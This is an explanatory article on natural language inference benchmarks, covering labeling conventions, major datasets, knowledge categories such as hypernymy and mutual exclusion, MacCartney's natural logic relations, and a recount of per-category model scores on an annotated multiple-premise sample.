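# Knowledge and Reasoning Categories in Natural Language Inference Benchmarks

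## What an inference item asks and why items are sorted by the knowledge they need

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The reader picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis very probably holds given the premise, contradiction if it very probably does not, and neutral if it may or may not hold. Researchers have used sets of such pairs since the 1990s to measure how well computer programs understand language. The task is also called recognizing textual entailment (RTE), and Poliak (2020) notes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that papers often use the two names interchangeably.

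The premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog" can illustrate all three labels. The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment. "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, since she may have stopped on a walk to take a call, or the dog may be a stranger's. "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction.

These judgments require different kinds of knowledge and reasoning. The first takes little more than English grammar, because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. The sleeping woman example requires knowing that people do not hold phone conversations in their sleep. The dog walk example requires seeing that the scene fits a walk but also fits many other situations. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the three relations as depending on word meanings and real-world knowledge. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of labeled items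 for comparing systems, mixes thousands of such pairs. Researchers have sorted the items into phenomenon categories based on the knowledge or reasoning a reader needs to reach the label.

### How sure the reader has to be

In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B only if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. A news report entails little by that test, and benchmark builders chose a looser one. Under the usual standard, given in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a premise entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

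PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) gives an example of the difference. The premise reports that a gun battle at Guadalajara's airport in May 1993 killed seven people, including Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organizers concede that the cardinal could, in theory, have been severely wounded in the shootout and died of it in 1994, but they count the pair as an entailment because the context seems to imply that he died in 1993.

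Other teams have worded the threshold for entailment differently. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked workers for a sentence that was "definitely" true. But the same instructions told workers to use "what you know about the world", which allows many inferences that "definitely" would seem to exclude. Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, paired each hypothesis with four captions of one photograph. They deliberately chose "very probably" because they wanted labels to reflect what readers assume as well as what logic requires.

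Readers differ on how likely a hypothesis must be to count as "very probably" true. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments on each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on 58% of them. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral is unsurprising, since it borders both of the other labels.

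The looser standard also explains how world knowledge can decide a label. Word meanings alone do not rule out a cardinal who lingers until 1994, so a strict judge would have to label the pair neutral, along with every other item that depends on how things usually go.

### The same-event convention

Suppose the premise is "a cat is sleeping on the bed" and the hypothesis is "a dog is sleeping on the bed." Both can be true, since a bed has room for two animals. But Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) point out in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* that the pair is a contradiction under the guidelines of two of the largest datasets. Annotators had to assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same thing, and no animal is both a cat and a dog.

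Some convention of this kind is hard to avoid, as Bowman and colleagues show with a pair of sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If annotators do not assume that both sentences describe the same sinking, the pair is neutral, and the contradiction label would then apply only to pairs of broad universal statements. If annotators always assume a single event, a report that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the Supreme Court would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", which is absurd.

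Bowman and colleagues eased the problem by tying every pair to a photograph. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker can safely assume that the photo shows one prominent dog and write about that dog. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, then used government documents and telephone calls, which have no photo to establish the scene. After piloting the instructions, they were surprised to find agreement almost unchanged. Individual annotators matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the photo captions.

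### Where the items come from

Five datasets supply most of the evidence about categories. The oldest is the RTE series, which began in 2005. For the first challenge, annotators took premises mainly from news text and wrote or selected hypotheses to match seven applications, such as question answering and machine translation. They used only two labels, True and False, so they marked both contradicted and merely unsupported hypotheses False.

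*A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs. Its premises come from photo captions and video descriptions. A program generated the hypotheses, and Lai and colleagues quote one of its failures: "A motorcycle is riding standing up on the seat of the vehicle".

SNLI, the Stanford dataset by Bowman and colleagues, is far larger, with about 570,000 pairs. Nearly all its premises are photo captions. Crowd workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. MultiNLI, by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, has 433,000 pairs collected the same way, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and transcribed phone calls.

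In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the dataset ANLI by giving crowd workers a passage and a target label and asking them to write a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. Other people then checked the labels. The team ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. The passages came from Wikipedia at first, and later also from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

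The knowledge an item requires depends partly on who wrote the hypothesis and what they were rewarded for. Lai and colleagues observe that SNLI workers often kept the premise's structure and vocabulary, so many items mainly involve replacing a word with a synonym or a more specific term. ANLI writers earned a bonus for each verified item that fooled the model, which gave them a reason to search for whatever the current model lacked. Writers' habits can also allow a program to predict the label without seeing the premise.

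### Four categories, and what one score hides

Lai and colleagues sorted a sample of their items by the knowledge or reasoning a reader needs to choose the correct label. Four of their categories make a good starting point, and the first three correspond to exact relations between sets.

*Equivalence* holds when two words or phrases can replace each other without a significant change of meaning. For example, someone who is climbing a rock face also "scales" a cliff. *Hypernymy* holds when one word or phrase is more general than another, as "person" is than "man". The general term is the hypernym and the specific one is the hyponym. A premise about a man entails a hypothesis about a person, but the reverse doesn't hold because the person may not be a man.

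*Mutual exclusion* means that two descriptions cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. For example, doctors who are performing surgery are not having lunch. The category depends on the same-event convention, since other doctors may be at lunch. *World knowledge* covers facts and the usual course of events, beyond what the words mean. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a reader infers that children in a potato sack race are having fun, but might not infer the same about a marathon runner, although both are in races.

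Researchers usually report a model's benchmark result as an aggregate score, the share of all items that the model labels correctly. Two models can have the same score but correctly label items that require quite different knowledge. The numbers in this table are invented, and each item belongs to only one category.

| Category (invented data) | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
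| Equivalence | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Hypernymy | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Mutual exclusion | 25 | 19 | 22 |
| World knowledge | 25 | 14 | 23 |
| All items | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Model A is good with words but poor at predicting what is likely to happen in the world, and Model B is nearly the reverse. Anyone choosing between them for a particular job would want to know this, but a score of 80% doesn't show it.

The tie also depends on the benchmark's mix of categories. If categories don't overlap, the aggregate score is a weighted average, Σ p_c·a_c, where p_c is the share of items in category c and a_c is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a second benchmark has 40% equivalence items, 30% hypernymy, 20% mutual exclusion and 10% world knowledge. If both models keep their accuracy in each category, A scores about 87% on this benchmark and B about 76%.

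Of the three models that Lai and colleagues compared on their annotated sample, the one with the best overall accuracy did not lead in every category. Scores also don't carry over from one benchmark to another. Lappin reports that large language models do well on test items that resemble their training data but quickly lose accuracy on items from elsewhere. A change in the mix of categories could explain part of such a drop, but readers can't check this from an aggregate score.

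### In the text, or needed for the label

Researchers have used two quite different rules to decide when an item belongs to a category. The easier rule is to tag a phenomenon whenever it is present. Williams and colleagues did this automatically for MultiNLI, using a parser's part-of-speech tags and lists of key words. For example, any pair containing the word "if" got the tag for conditionals. This method can cover a whole dataset with almost no manual work, and it revealed useful differences between the two big datasets. Modal verbs such as "should" appeared in fewer than 1% of SNLI pairs and in 28% of MultiNLI pairs.

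But a sentence can contain a phenomenon that doesn't affect the inference. Consider an invented premise, "If the rain stops, the men in orange vests will finish the roof", with the hypothesis "The men are wearing vests". The pair gets the conditional tag, but a reader can judge the hypothesis while ignoring the conditional. This may be one reason why presence tags revealed so little about MultiNLI's three baseline models, whose average accuracy on the tagged subsets stayed within about three points of their overall accuracy.

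Negation was a partial exception. The models did slightly better on pairs that contained it than on the rest. About 31% of MultiNLI pairs contained negation, and 48% of those were contradictions, compared with roughly a third of all pairs. Williams and colleagues suspected that the models were using negation to predict contradiction. If so, their higher score is not evidence that they understood negation.

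The more laborious rule is to tag a phenomenon only when the label depends on it. Adina Williams and colleagues applied this rule to ANLI. A program cannot easily identify which parts of a sentence a human reader would use, so one linguist tagged all 3,200 development pairs by hand, which took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 of them, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about broad tags and 75% of those about finer ones.

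The study sets chance agreement at 50%, which is too low for a rare tag. If two annotators each gave a tag to one pair in ten at random, they would still agree on 82% of pairs, mostly because both left it off. So the agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each tag is. Contribution tags are closer to what we want to know about a model, but they depend much more on the annotator's judgment.

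Under either rule, an item can carry several tags. For example, SNLI has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". To infer the hypothesis, a reader must know that soccer is a kind of sport, which is hypernymy, and that "males" means "men", which is equivalence or close to it. In the sample of 100 items that Lai and colleagues annotated, the counts for their seven categories add up to 128. A model's failure on one item can therefore lower its scores in several categories.

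An ANLI item shows how hard it can be to find the cause of such a failure. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is entailment. To reach that label, a reader in 2019 had to know the current year, subtract each release year from it, and accept that one title could refer to both films. The linguist's tags for the item include facts, ages and wordplay. The model answered "contradiction", which could result from a gap in any of the three.

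## The set relations behind equivalence, hypernymy and exclusion

Equivalence, hypernymy and mutual exclusion can be defined exactly if each word stands for the set of things it describes. "Dog" stands for the set of all dogs, "animal" for a larger set that contains it, and "cat" for a set that shares no members with "dog". Natural logic uses such relations between ordinary words and phrases to draw inferences without first translating sentences into a formal language. Earlier versions covered containment but not exclusion, so they could be used to derive "Garfield is a mammal" from "Garfield is a cat", but not to derive "Garfield is not a fish" from "Garfield is a mammal". In *Natural Language Inference*, a dissertation that draws on joint work with Christopher Manning, MacCartney (2009) added exclusion and worked out how the relations combine.

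### Seven relations between two sets

Any two sets x and y divide the universe U of things under discussion into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region either has members or is empty, which gives 2⁴ = 16 cases. In nine of them, x or y is empty or equal to U. MacCartney takes the other seven as his basic relations and leaves out these nine because people seldom use words that describe nothing ("round square cupola") or everything ("exists").

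In the table, x ∩ y is the set of things in both x and y, x ∪ y is the set of things in at least one of them, and ∅ is the empty set. x ⊂ y means y contains all of x and something more. The last column gives the label for a premise that applies x to something and a hypothesis that applies y to the same thing.

| Relation | Set definition | Example (x, y) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa | Entailment |
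| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | y ⊂ x | Asian, Thai | Neutral |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | able, unable | Contradiction |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog | Contradiction |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, non-ape | Neutral |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo | Neutral |

Negation and alternation differ in whether something can fall under neither word. "Able" and "unable" are related by negation because everything is one or the other, whereas "cat" and "dog" are related by alternation because a parrot is neither. Most antonyms are also alternations. Lukewarm water, for example, is neither hot nor cold. In cover, everything falls under at least one of the two terms, and some things fall under both. Everything is an animal or a non-ape, and a dog is both. Hardly any everyday word pairs stand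 in this relation, and it matters mainly in sentences containing "not".

Annotators' categories are coarser than these relations. Hypernymy includes both forward and reverse entailment. Even in the simplest sentences, a hypernymy tag doesn't determine the label, because it doesn't record which term is in the premise. Mutual exclusion includes negation and alternation. Compatibility, where two descriptions can both be true of the same thing and neither implies the other, includes cover and independence. World knowledge has no row in the table.

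The same definitions work for whole sentences if each sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences contradict each other when their sets have no situation in common.

### Joining relations

Suppose the premise is "Rex is a poodle" and the hypothesis is "Rex is a cat". A dictionary may have no entry that links "poodle" to "cat", but two ordinary facts about dogs are enough:

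1. Every poodle is a dog, so poodle ⊂ dog.
2. No dog is a cat, so dog ∩ cat = ∅.
3. Anything that was both a poodle and a cat would, by step 1, be both a dog and a cat. Step 2 rules that out, so poodle ∩ cat = ∅.
4. A parrot is neither a poodle nor a cat, so poodle ∪ cat ≠ U.

The relation between "poodle" and "cat" is therefore alternation, and the label is contradiction. MacCartney calls combining two relations in this way a join. Joining forward entailment with alternation always gives alternation.

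Of the 49 possible joins, 17 leave more than one relation possible. For example, "dog" is more general than "poodle", and "poodle" excludes both "beagle" and "cat". But "dog" contains "beagle" and excludes "cat", so reverse entailment followed by alternation doesn't determine a single relation. Two exclusions in a row can even link synonyms, since gasoline is not water and water is not petrol, yet gasoline is petrol. The problem is worst in long chains. When MacCartney joined randomly chosen relations by computer, no information remained after five joins on average.

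### How "not" changes the label

The rest of the sentence can also change the relation between two words. MacCartney calls this projection. The easiest case is "not", because it replaces a set with everything outside it.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment between a word and its hypernym. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", where "dog" is the hypernym, but "Rex is not a dog" entails "Rex is not a poodle". The entailment reverses because the set of non-poodles contains every non-dog, as well as dogs of other breeds, such as beagles.

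Alternation changes more. "Dog" and "cat" have no members in common, so nothing can fail to be at least one of "not a dog" and "not a cat":

not-dog ∪ not-cat = U

A parrot is both of these things, so the two sets overlap:

not-dog ∩ not-cat ≠ ∅

Two sets are in the cover relation if they overlap and together contain everything, and the label for cover is neutral. For example, given the premise "Rex is not a dog", the hypothesis "Rex is not a cat" is true if Rex is a parrot and false if Rex is a cat. Only equivalence, negation and independence keep the same label when "not" is added to both sentences.

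Whether two words that exclude each other produce sentences that do the same depends on the context. "Everyone was early" excludes "everyone was late", but "someone was early" is compatible with "someone was late". Many verbs also block exclusion. A person who eats cats may eat dogs too, although the same-event convention may lead an annotator to call that pair a contradiction. For hypernymy, two reversals can cancel out. "Nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction of entailment, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", the same direction as from "pants" to "clothes".

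So the relation between two words does not determine the label without the context. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it met an exclusive pair such as "dog" and "cat" would do well on plain sentences about Rex and fail on the ones with "not". A high category score on a test with only plain sentences would therefore not show that the model is competent at mutual exclusion.

### From words to whole sentences

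MacCartney's procedure combines joins and projection. It turns the premise into the hypothesis one edit at a time, finds the relation each edit produces, adjusts it for the context, and joins the results. For example, getting from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle" takes three edits.

| Edit | Relation from the edit | After projection | Joined so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | Alternation | Alternation | Alternation |
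| Insert "not" | Negation | Negation | Forward entailment |
| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |

The final relation is forward entailment, so the label is entailment. The key step is the middle one, which uses the fact that no cat is a dog.

The procedure cannot show that "Not all birds fly" means the same as "Some birds do not fly". Three edits separate the two sentences, and applying them in any of the six orders still leaves five possible relations between the sentences. The procedure also has no general way to combine two premises.

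MacCartney implemented the procedure in a program called NatLog and tested it on 183 problems from FraCaS, a set of textbook-style inferences from the 1990s. NatLog answered 70.5% correctly, compared with 55.7% for always answering "yes". It solved 43 of the 44 problems about quantifiers such as "every" and "no", but only 6 of the 25 about ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out. MacCartney had developed NatLog with FraCaS in mind and corrected its edit sequences by hand, so these results mainly show what the theory can express.

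News text was harder for NatLog, which had an accuracy of 59.4% on the third RTE challenge, a two-label task. When it predicted entailment it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 36% of the entailments. Adding its predictions to a broader Stanford system still raised that system's score from 60.5% to 64.5%.

### Adding the relations to a paraphrase database

A procedure like this needs a supply of word relations, and NatLog got many of them from WordNet, a database in which linguists linked words by hand to their synonyms, antonyms and more general terms. WordNet has about 155,000 words but covers fewer than 1% of the two- and three-word phrases in SICK. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) is much larger, with over 150 million rules for replacing one expression with another. It pairs English phrases that share a foreign translation, such as "incarcerated" and "put in prison", which can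 both correspond to the German "festgenommen".

But a shared translation is only a rough sign of shared meaning. PPDB also pairs "little girl" with "girl", "nobody" with "someone", and "car" with "family". In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues set out to label the pairs with a version of MacCartney's relations. They merged negation with alternation and dropped cover, whose practical use they doubted. They also split independent pairs into those with some other connection, such as "swim" and "water", and those with none.

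To get examples, the team took about 9,600 PPDB pairs that occur in SICK, with one phrase in a premise and the other in its hypothesis. Five crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority judgment became its label. Agreement was only moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.56). The team then trained a statistical classifier on half of the pairs to choose among five classes: equivalence, hypernymy in either direction, exclusion, other relation, and unrelated.

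The classifier drew on WordNet, spelling, shared translations and the way phrases occur in English text. Some patterns in the text were good clues, such as "separate X from Y" for exclusion. But English text alone did not distinguish equivalence from exclusion well, presumably because words such as "boy" and "girl" appear in similar sentences. A classifier that used only clues from English text mistook 26% of exclusive pairs for equivalent ones. With only translation clues the figure was 6%, but that classifier recognized just 5% of hypernym pairs. With all the clues, accuracy on the held-out half was 79%.

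Pavlick and colleagues then gave the predicted relations to Nutcracker, a program that translates sentences into formal logic and searches for a proof of entailment or contradiction. If it finds neither, it answers "neutral". These are its results on the SICK test set, where always answering "neutral" scores 56.4%.

| Source of word relations | Accuracy | Pairs with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 878 |
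| WordNet | 77.5% | 1,051 |
| PPDB, all pairs treated as equivalent | 77.5% | 1,091 |
| PPDB with predicted relations | 78.0% | 1,197 |
| WordNet and PPDB with predicted relations | 78.4% | 1,230 |
| WordNet and PPDB with human labels | 78.6% | 1,232 |

The team highlights a 17% increase in proofs, from 1,051 with WordNet alone to 1,230 with WordNet and PPDB together. PPDB alone gives about 14% more proofs than WordNet alone. Combining the two raises accuracy by 0.9 points. The cleanest test of the labels themselves is the comparison with treating all PPDB pairs as equivalent. The labels add 106 proofs and half a point of accuracy, a real but modest benefit. The near tie in the last two rows suggests that better labels for the same pairs would hardly help.

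One of their examples shows why more knowledge does not always raise the score. SICK pairs "Someone is not playing piano" with "A person is playing a keyboard" and labels them neutral. With the human word labels, Nutcracker finds a contradiction. The automatic classifier wrongly labels "piano" and "keyboard" as unrelated, so Nutcracker finds no proof and defaults to neutral, the correct answer.

### Inferences with no word relation behind them

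The best combination produced proofs for only 25% of the SICK test pairs, although about 44% of SICK pairs are entailments or contradictions. Some of the shortfall comes from missing dictionary entries, but some inferences don't depend on any set relation between words.

Suppose the premise is that two people are giving directions to a tourist, and the hypothesis is that they are standing. Some people give directions from cars, and most people who are standing are not giving directions, so the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. The relation is therefore independence, which the theory maps to neutral, even though many readers would find the hypothesis very probable.

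A missing set relation can be added by hand, but containment allows no exceptions, so this works only for facts that always hold. MacCartney does it with "All men are mortal", which he treats as a forward entailment from "men" to "mortal". Adding a forward entailment from "giving directions" to "standing" would produce the desired label here. It would also entail that a driver giving directions from her seat is standing, because whatever is true of everyone giving directions is true of every subset of them.

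Benchmarks contain many such items. Pavlick (2017), in *Compositional Lexical Semantics in Natural Language Inference*, cites a SICK pair in which two dogs running along a beach are inferred to be playing. She calls the inference sensible but "in no way logically entailed". She also lists an SNLI pair in which "High fashion ladies wait outside a tram" contradicts a hypothesis that the women do not care what clothes they wear, although no dictionary would list wearing high fashion and indifference to clothes as opposites.

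Other inferences are nearly certain but need more than word relations. In MacCartney's example premise, the First Family's flight to Paris left Washington at 11am and lasted six hours. A reader can conclude that the First Lady was not in France at 2pm, but this requires clock arithmetic, some geography and knowing that she belongs to the First Family.

The boundary between lexical relations and world knowledge is blurry even for single words. MacCartney treats "skiing" and "sleeping" as exclusive because someone who is skiing is surely not asleep. This is as much a fact about skiing as about the word, so an annotator could reasonably label it either mutual exclusion or world knowledge.

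### What logic-based and hybrid systems find and miss

Systems that rely on proofs are usually right when they find one, but they miss many inferences. *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) collects results on SICK for several of these systems. LangPro, a natural logic prover from 2017, had a precision of 98.0%, so nearly all its positive findings were correct. Its recall, the share of all possible correct findings that it made, was 58.1%. A trainable prover published by LangPro's author in 2020 had higher recall (67.9%) but lower precision (94.3%). BERT, a neural language model from 2018, scored around 86% on both measures.

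Chen and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in NeuralLog, a system that searches for a path from premise to hypothesis by replacing words with more general or more specific ones where the context allows. A neural model handles rewordings that the logical rules would miss, such as "tall man" and "man who is tall". NeuralLog reached 90.3% accuracy on SICK, compared with 86.7% for BERT and 84.4% for the best purely logical system.

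NeuralLog's accuracy fell to 71.4% without its neural part and to 74.7% without its logical replacements. The team concluded that the two parts contribute equally. But every purely logical system in their comparison scored higher than 71.4%, so that figure probably reflects how heavily NeuralLog depends on its neural part more than what logic can do alone.

Among its remaining errors, NeuralLog failed to infer that a cyclist was performing a trick from a sentence about a man doing a bicycle trick in midair, because it lacked the link between the man's activity and the word "cyclist". Some other errors came from inconsistent labels in SICK, which marks a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral, but a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one as a contradiction. Either label makes sense, depending on whether the two sentences are assumed to describe the same event.

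SNLI has been much harder for provers, and the first difficulty is parsing its sentences. In *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools*, Marji, Nighojkar and Licato (2020) used a parser that converts a restricted form of English directly into logic. At first it could handle only 7.06% of their SNLI material, and rules for rewriting the grammar raised this to 16.61%. Every entailment that the prover then predicted was correct, but it found no contradictions, and overall accuracy was about 28.7%, below the one in three expected from guessing. They report percentages without counts, so the perfect precision on entailment may rest on few pairs.

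Marji and colleagues next added hypernyms from WordNet and a rule to make other nouns exclude each other. Correct entailment predictions dropped from 100% to 38.3%. The exclusion rule may have caused most of this drop. Under their formula, everything belongs to exactly one of any two nouns that WordNet doesn't link as general and specific, which makes the relation negation when it should usually be alternation.

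Applying the rule to every pair among three such nouns produces a contradiction. If something is a dog, it can be neither a ball nor a beach, but the rule for "ball" and "beach" requires it to be one of them. If it is not a dog, it must be both a ball and a beach, which the same rule forbids. A prover can derive anything from contradictory assumptions, including a false entailment.

They also found an SNLI pair in which "Two young girls hug" is labeled as entailing "The girls are happy". Their prover returned "neutral", and they counted the item as mislabeled. The label is wrong under strict logic, but it is defensible if an entailment only has to be very probable.

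*Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the parsing bottleneck by having a neural model predict a set relation for each phrase of the hypothesis. Fixed tables then handle projection and joining. Trained on SNLI, the system scored 87.5% on SNLI's test set, compared with 90.1% for BERT. It did much better than BERT on two tests in which about half the contexts reverse hypernymy, as "not" does, scoring 87.8% to BERT's 53.0% on MoNLI and 66.7% to 45.9% on MED.

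Chen and colleagues report that a version of BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% of MED's ordinary items right but only 22.8% of the reversed ones. The second score is far below chance for a task with two possible answers, which suggests that BERT treated reversed contexts as if they were ordinary. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI and MultiNLI consist mostly of ordinary contexts, so training on them does little to teach a model the difference. These comparisons used neural models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how current ones would do.

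A system that predicts relations can also reach the right label from the wrong relations. A chain of only equivalences gives "entailment" whatever the sentences mean, so Feng and colleagues did not reward it in training. They also added a step that repaired doubtful chains, partly using WordNet. Removing that step left accuracy on SNLI practically unchanged at 87.6% but lowered accuracy on MoNLI from 87.8% to 74.4%, so SNLI accuracy alone would not have revealed the benefit of the repairs.

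## A worked case: one hundred annotated items from the multiple-premise dataset

Lai and colleagues found that their best model overall did not lead in every category, based on just 100 items sorted into seven categories. The sample is small enough to recount by hand, and the counts support much weaker conclusions than the percentages appear to. The models are long out of date, but the same checks apply to any table of scores by category.

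### Four captions and one hypothesis

The premises of each item in the multiple-premise dataset (MPE) are four captions that different people wrote independently for the same photograph. In one item, the captions describe two girls looking at a book, a couple laughing as they read on a train, two travelers reading together, and a woman next to a girl who is holding a book. The hypothesis is "Women smiling", and the label is entailment. No caption mentions a smile, so the reader has to infer it by combining all four.

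The dataset has 10,000 items, split into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. About 42% of the training items are contradictions, 32% are entailments and 26% are neutral.

People also judged each development hypothesis against one caption at a time, to show how much the labels depend on combining captions. For 21.8% of the items, none of the four single-caption labels matched the label based on all four together. For example, "The team waiting" is neutral given any one of four captions about a football player, but entailed by all four together.

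Simple voting doesn't recover the right answer either. Lai and colleagues counted entailment votes against contradiction votes, using the correct single-caption labels, and got 41.7% of the items right. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 40.2% for always choosing the most common label.

### Filters against easy word matches

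The hypotheses also come from captions, either the fifth caption of the same photograph or a caption of a random, unrelated photograph. Full captions contain details that the other writers may not mention, so the team shortened them with a tool called the denotation graph.

Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, had built this graph in 2014 from 31,783 photographs with five captions each. They define the visual denotation of a description s as the set of images it truthfully describes, where U is the set of all images:

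⟦s⟧ = {i ∈ U | s is a truthful description of i}

Every image of a poodle running on the beach is also an image of a dog running, so the first set of images is contained in the second. Hypernymy is based on the same containment relation. The graph's rules make a caption more general by dropping modifiers ("red shirt" becomes "shirt") or phrases such as "on the beach", extracting a shorter clause, or replacing a noun with its hypernym.

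Lai and colleagues discarded any more general version of a hypothesis caption that the same rules could also derive from a premise. If one premise was "A poodle runs on the beach", the hypothesis could not be "A dog runs". They also limited word overlap to 0.5, measured as the share of the hypothesis's words, excluding very common ones, that appear in at least one premise. The average overlap in the training data is 0.28, compared with 0.44 in SNLI.

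These filters affect how often each category occurs. The graph filter blocks only hypotheses that the rules can derive in full, so a hypernym can still appear as one step among several. In one such item, a girl is painting while she looks at a bird in a book, and the hypothesis is "A child painting a picture". The category counts below therefore describe this filtered dataset, and counts for other caption datasets may be quite different.

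The labels are also hard to predict from the hypotheses alone. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label without using the premises. On MPE, it gave every item the most common label and scored 42.4% on the test set.

The overlap limit probably explains little of this. In *Exploiting Open IE for Deriving Multiple Premises Entailment Corpus*, Víta and Klímek (2019) made another multiple-premise dataset by splitting SNLI premises into shorter statements. They applied the same limit of 0.5, but a hypothesis-only classifier still scored 67.1%, compared with 39.6% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses to fit a given label, whereas the people who wrote MPE's captions had no label in mind. The comparison is imperfect because Víta and Klímek used a newer classifier and four times as much training data.

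### How far the annotators agreed

In an earlier task, Young and colleagues paired four captions with a short hypothesis and labeled the items automatically, counting a hypothesis as true whenever it came from the same photograph as the captions. This was right for only just over half of those items, so Lai and colleagues collected five human judgments on each MPE item.

No label had a majority on 10% of the items, and the vote split three to two between entailment and contradiction on another 16%. The team decided all these cases by hand. The final label matches the majority vote on 82% of items, which implies they overruled a majority on about 8%.

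On average, 82% of workers agreed with the final label for entailments and 78% for contradictions, but only 42% did for neutral items. On a typical neutral item, about three workers in five chose entailment or contradiction instead, so a model marked wrong may well have given the same answer as some of the workers. This matters most for the compatibility category, where every item is neutral.

### The seven categories

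Lai and colleagues annotated a random sample of the development items. They tagged an item with a relation if at least one premise had that relation to the hypothesis, and they tagged equivalence and hypernymy separately for single words and for phrases.

| Category | Items | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Example (premise; hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word equivalence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | climbing; scales |
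| Word hypernymy | 19 | 6 | 6 | 7 | girl; child |
| Phrase equivalence | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | couple in their wedding attire; newlyweds |
| Phrase hypernymy | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | stretch their legs; doing exercises |
| Mutual exclusion | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | working at a computer; doing yoga |
| Compatibility | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | flying a kite; smiling |
| World knowledge | 35 | 14 | 9 | 12 | gives directions; standing |
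| All items | 100 | 31 | 29 | 40 | |

The seven contradictions under word hypernymy look odd, because a general term never excludes a specific one that falls under it. They appear there because the study also counts pairs such as "man" and "child" as hypernymy. Both words fall under "person", but their relation to each other is alternation. The study also mentions knowing that "a *bride* is not also a *cheerleader*" while discussing exclusion, compatibility and world knowledge, so it is unclear which category a pair of mutually exclusive nouns belongs in.

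The category counts add up to 128, so if no item has more than two tags, 28 items have two. The climbing item seems to need at least two tags, since its premise mentions "a person" and its hypothesis mentions the more specific "a rock climber". Because some items count toward more than one row, the seven rows are not independent tests.

Compatibility, mutual exclusion and world knowledge don't overlap, however. Compatibility applies only to neutral items and mutual exclusion only to contradictions, and the study defines world knowledge to exclude the other two categories. Together the three cover 78 items.

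### Three models and their scores

All three models use an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The plain LSTM model reads the four captions as one long text and then reads the hypothesis. The attention model does the same, but for each word of the hypothesis it gives more weight to the caption words that seem most relevant. The sum-of-experts model compares the hypothesis with each caption separately and adds up the four results.

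The team trained each model on SNLI and then on MPE. On the test set, the attention model scored 64.0%, the LSTM 60.4% and the sum of experts 60.0%. The next table shows how many items in the annotated sample each model got right, calculated from the study's percentages. The 95% confidence intervals are not from the study.

| Category | Items | LSTM | Sum of experts | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
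| Word equivalence | 16 | 8 (28–72%) | 9 (33–77%) | 11 (44–86%) |
| Word hypernymy | 19 | 10 (32–73%) | 9 (27–68%) | 10 (32–73%) |
| Phrase equivalence | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Phrase hypernymy | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mutual exclusion | 25 | 17 (48–83%) | 18 (52–86%) | 15 (41–77%) |
| Compatibility | 18 | 9 (29–71%) | 11 (39–80%) | 9 (29–71%) |
| World knowledge | 35 | 20 (41–72%) | 22 (46–77%) | 16 (30–62%) |

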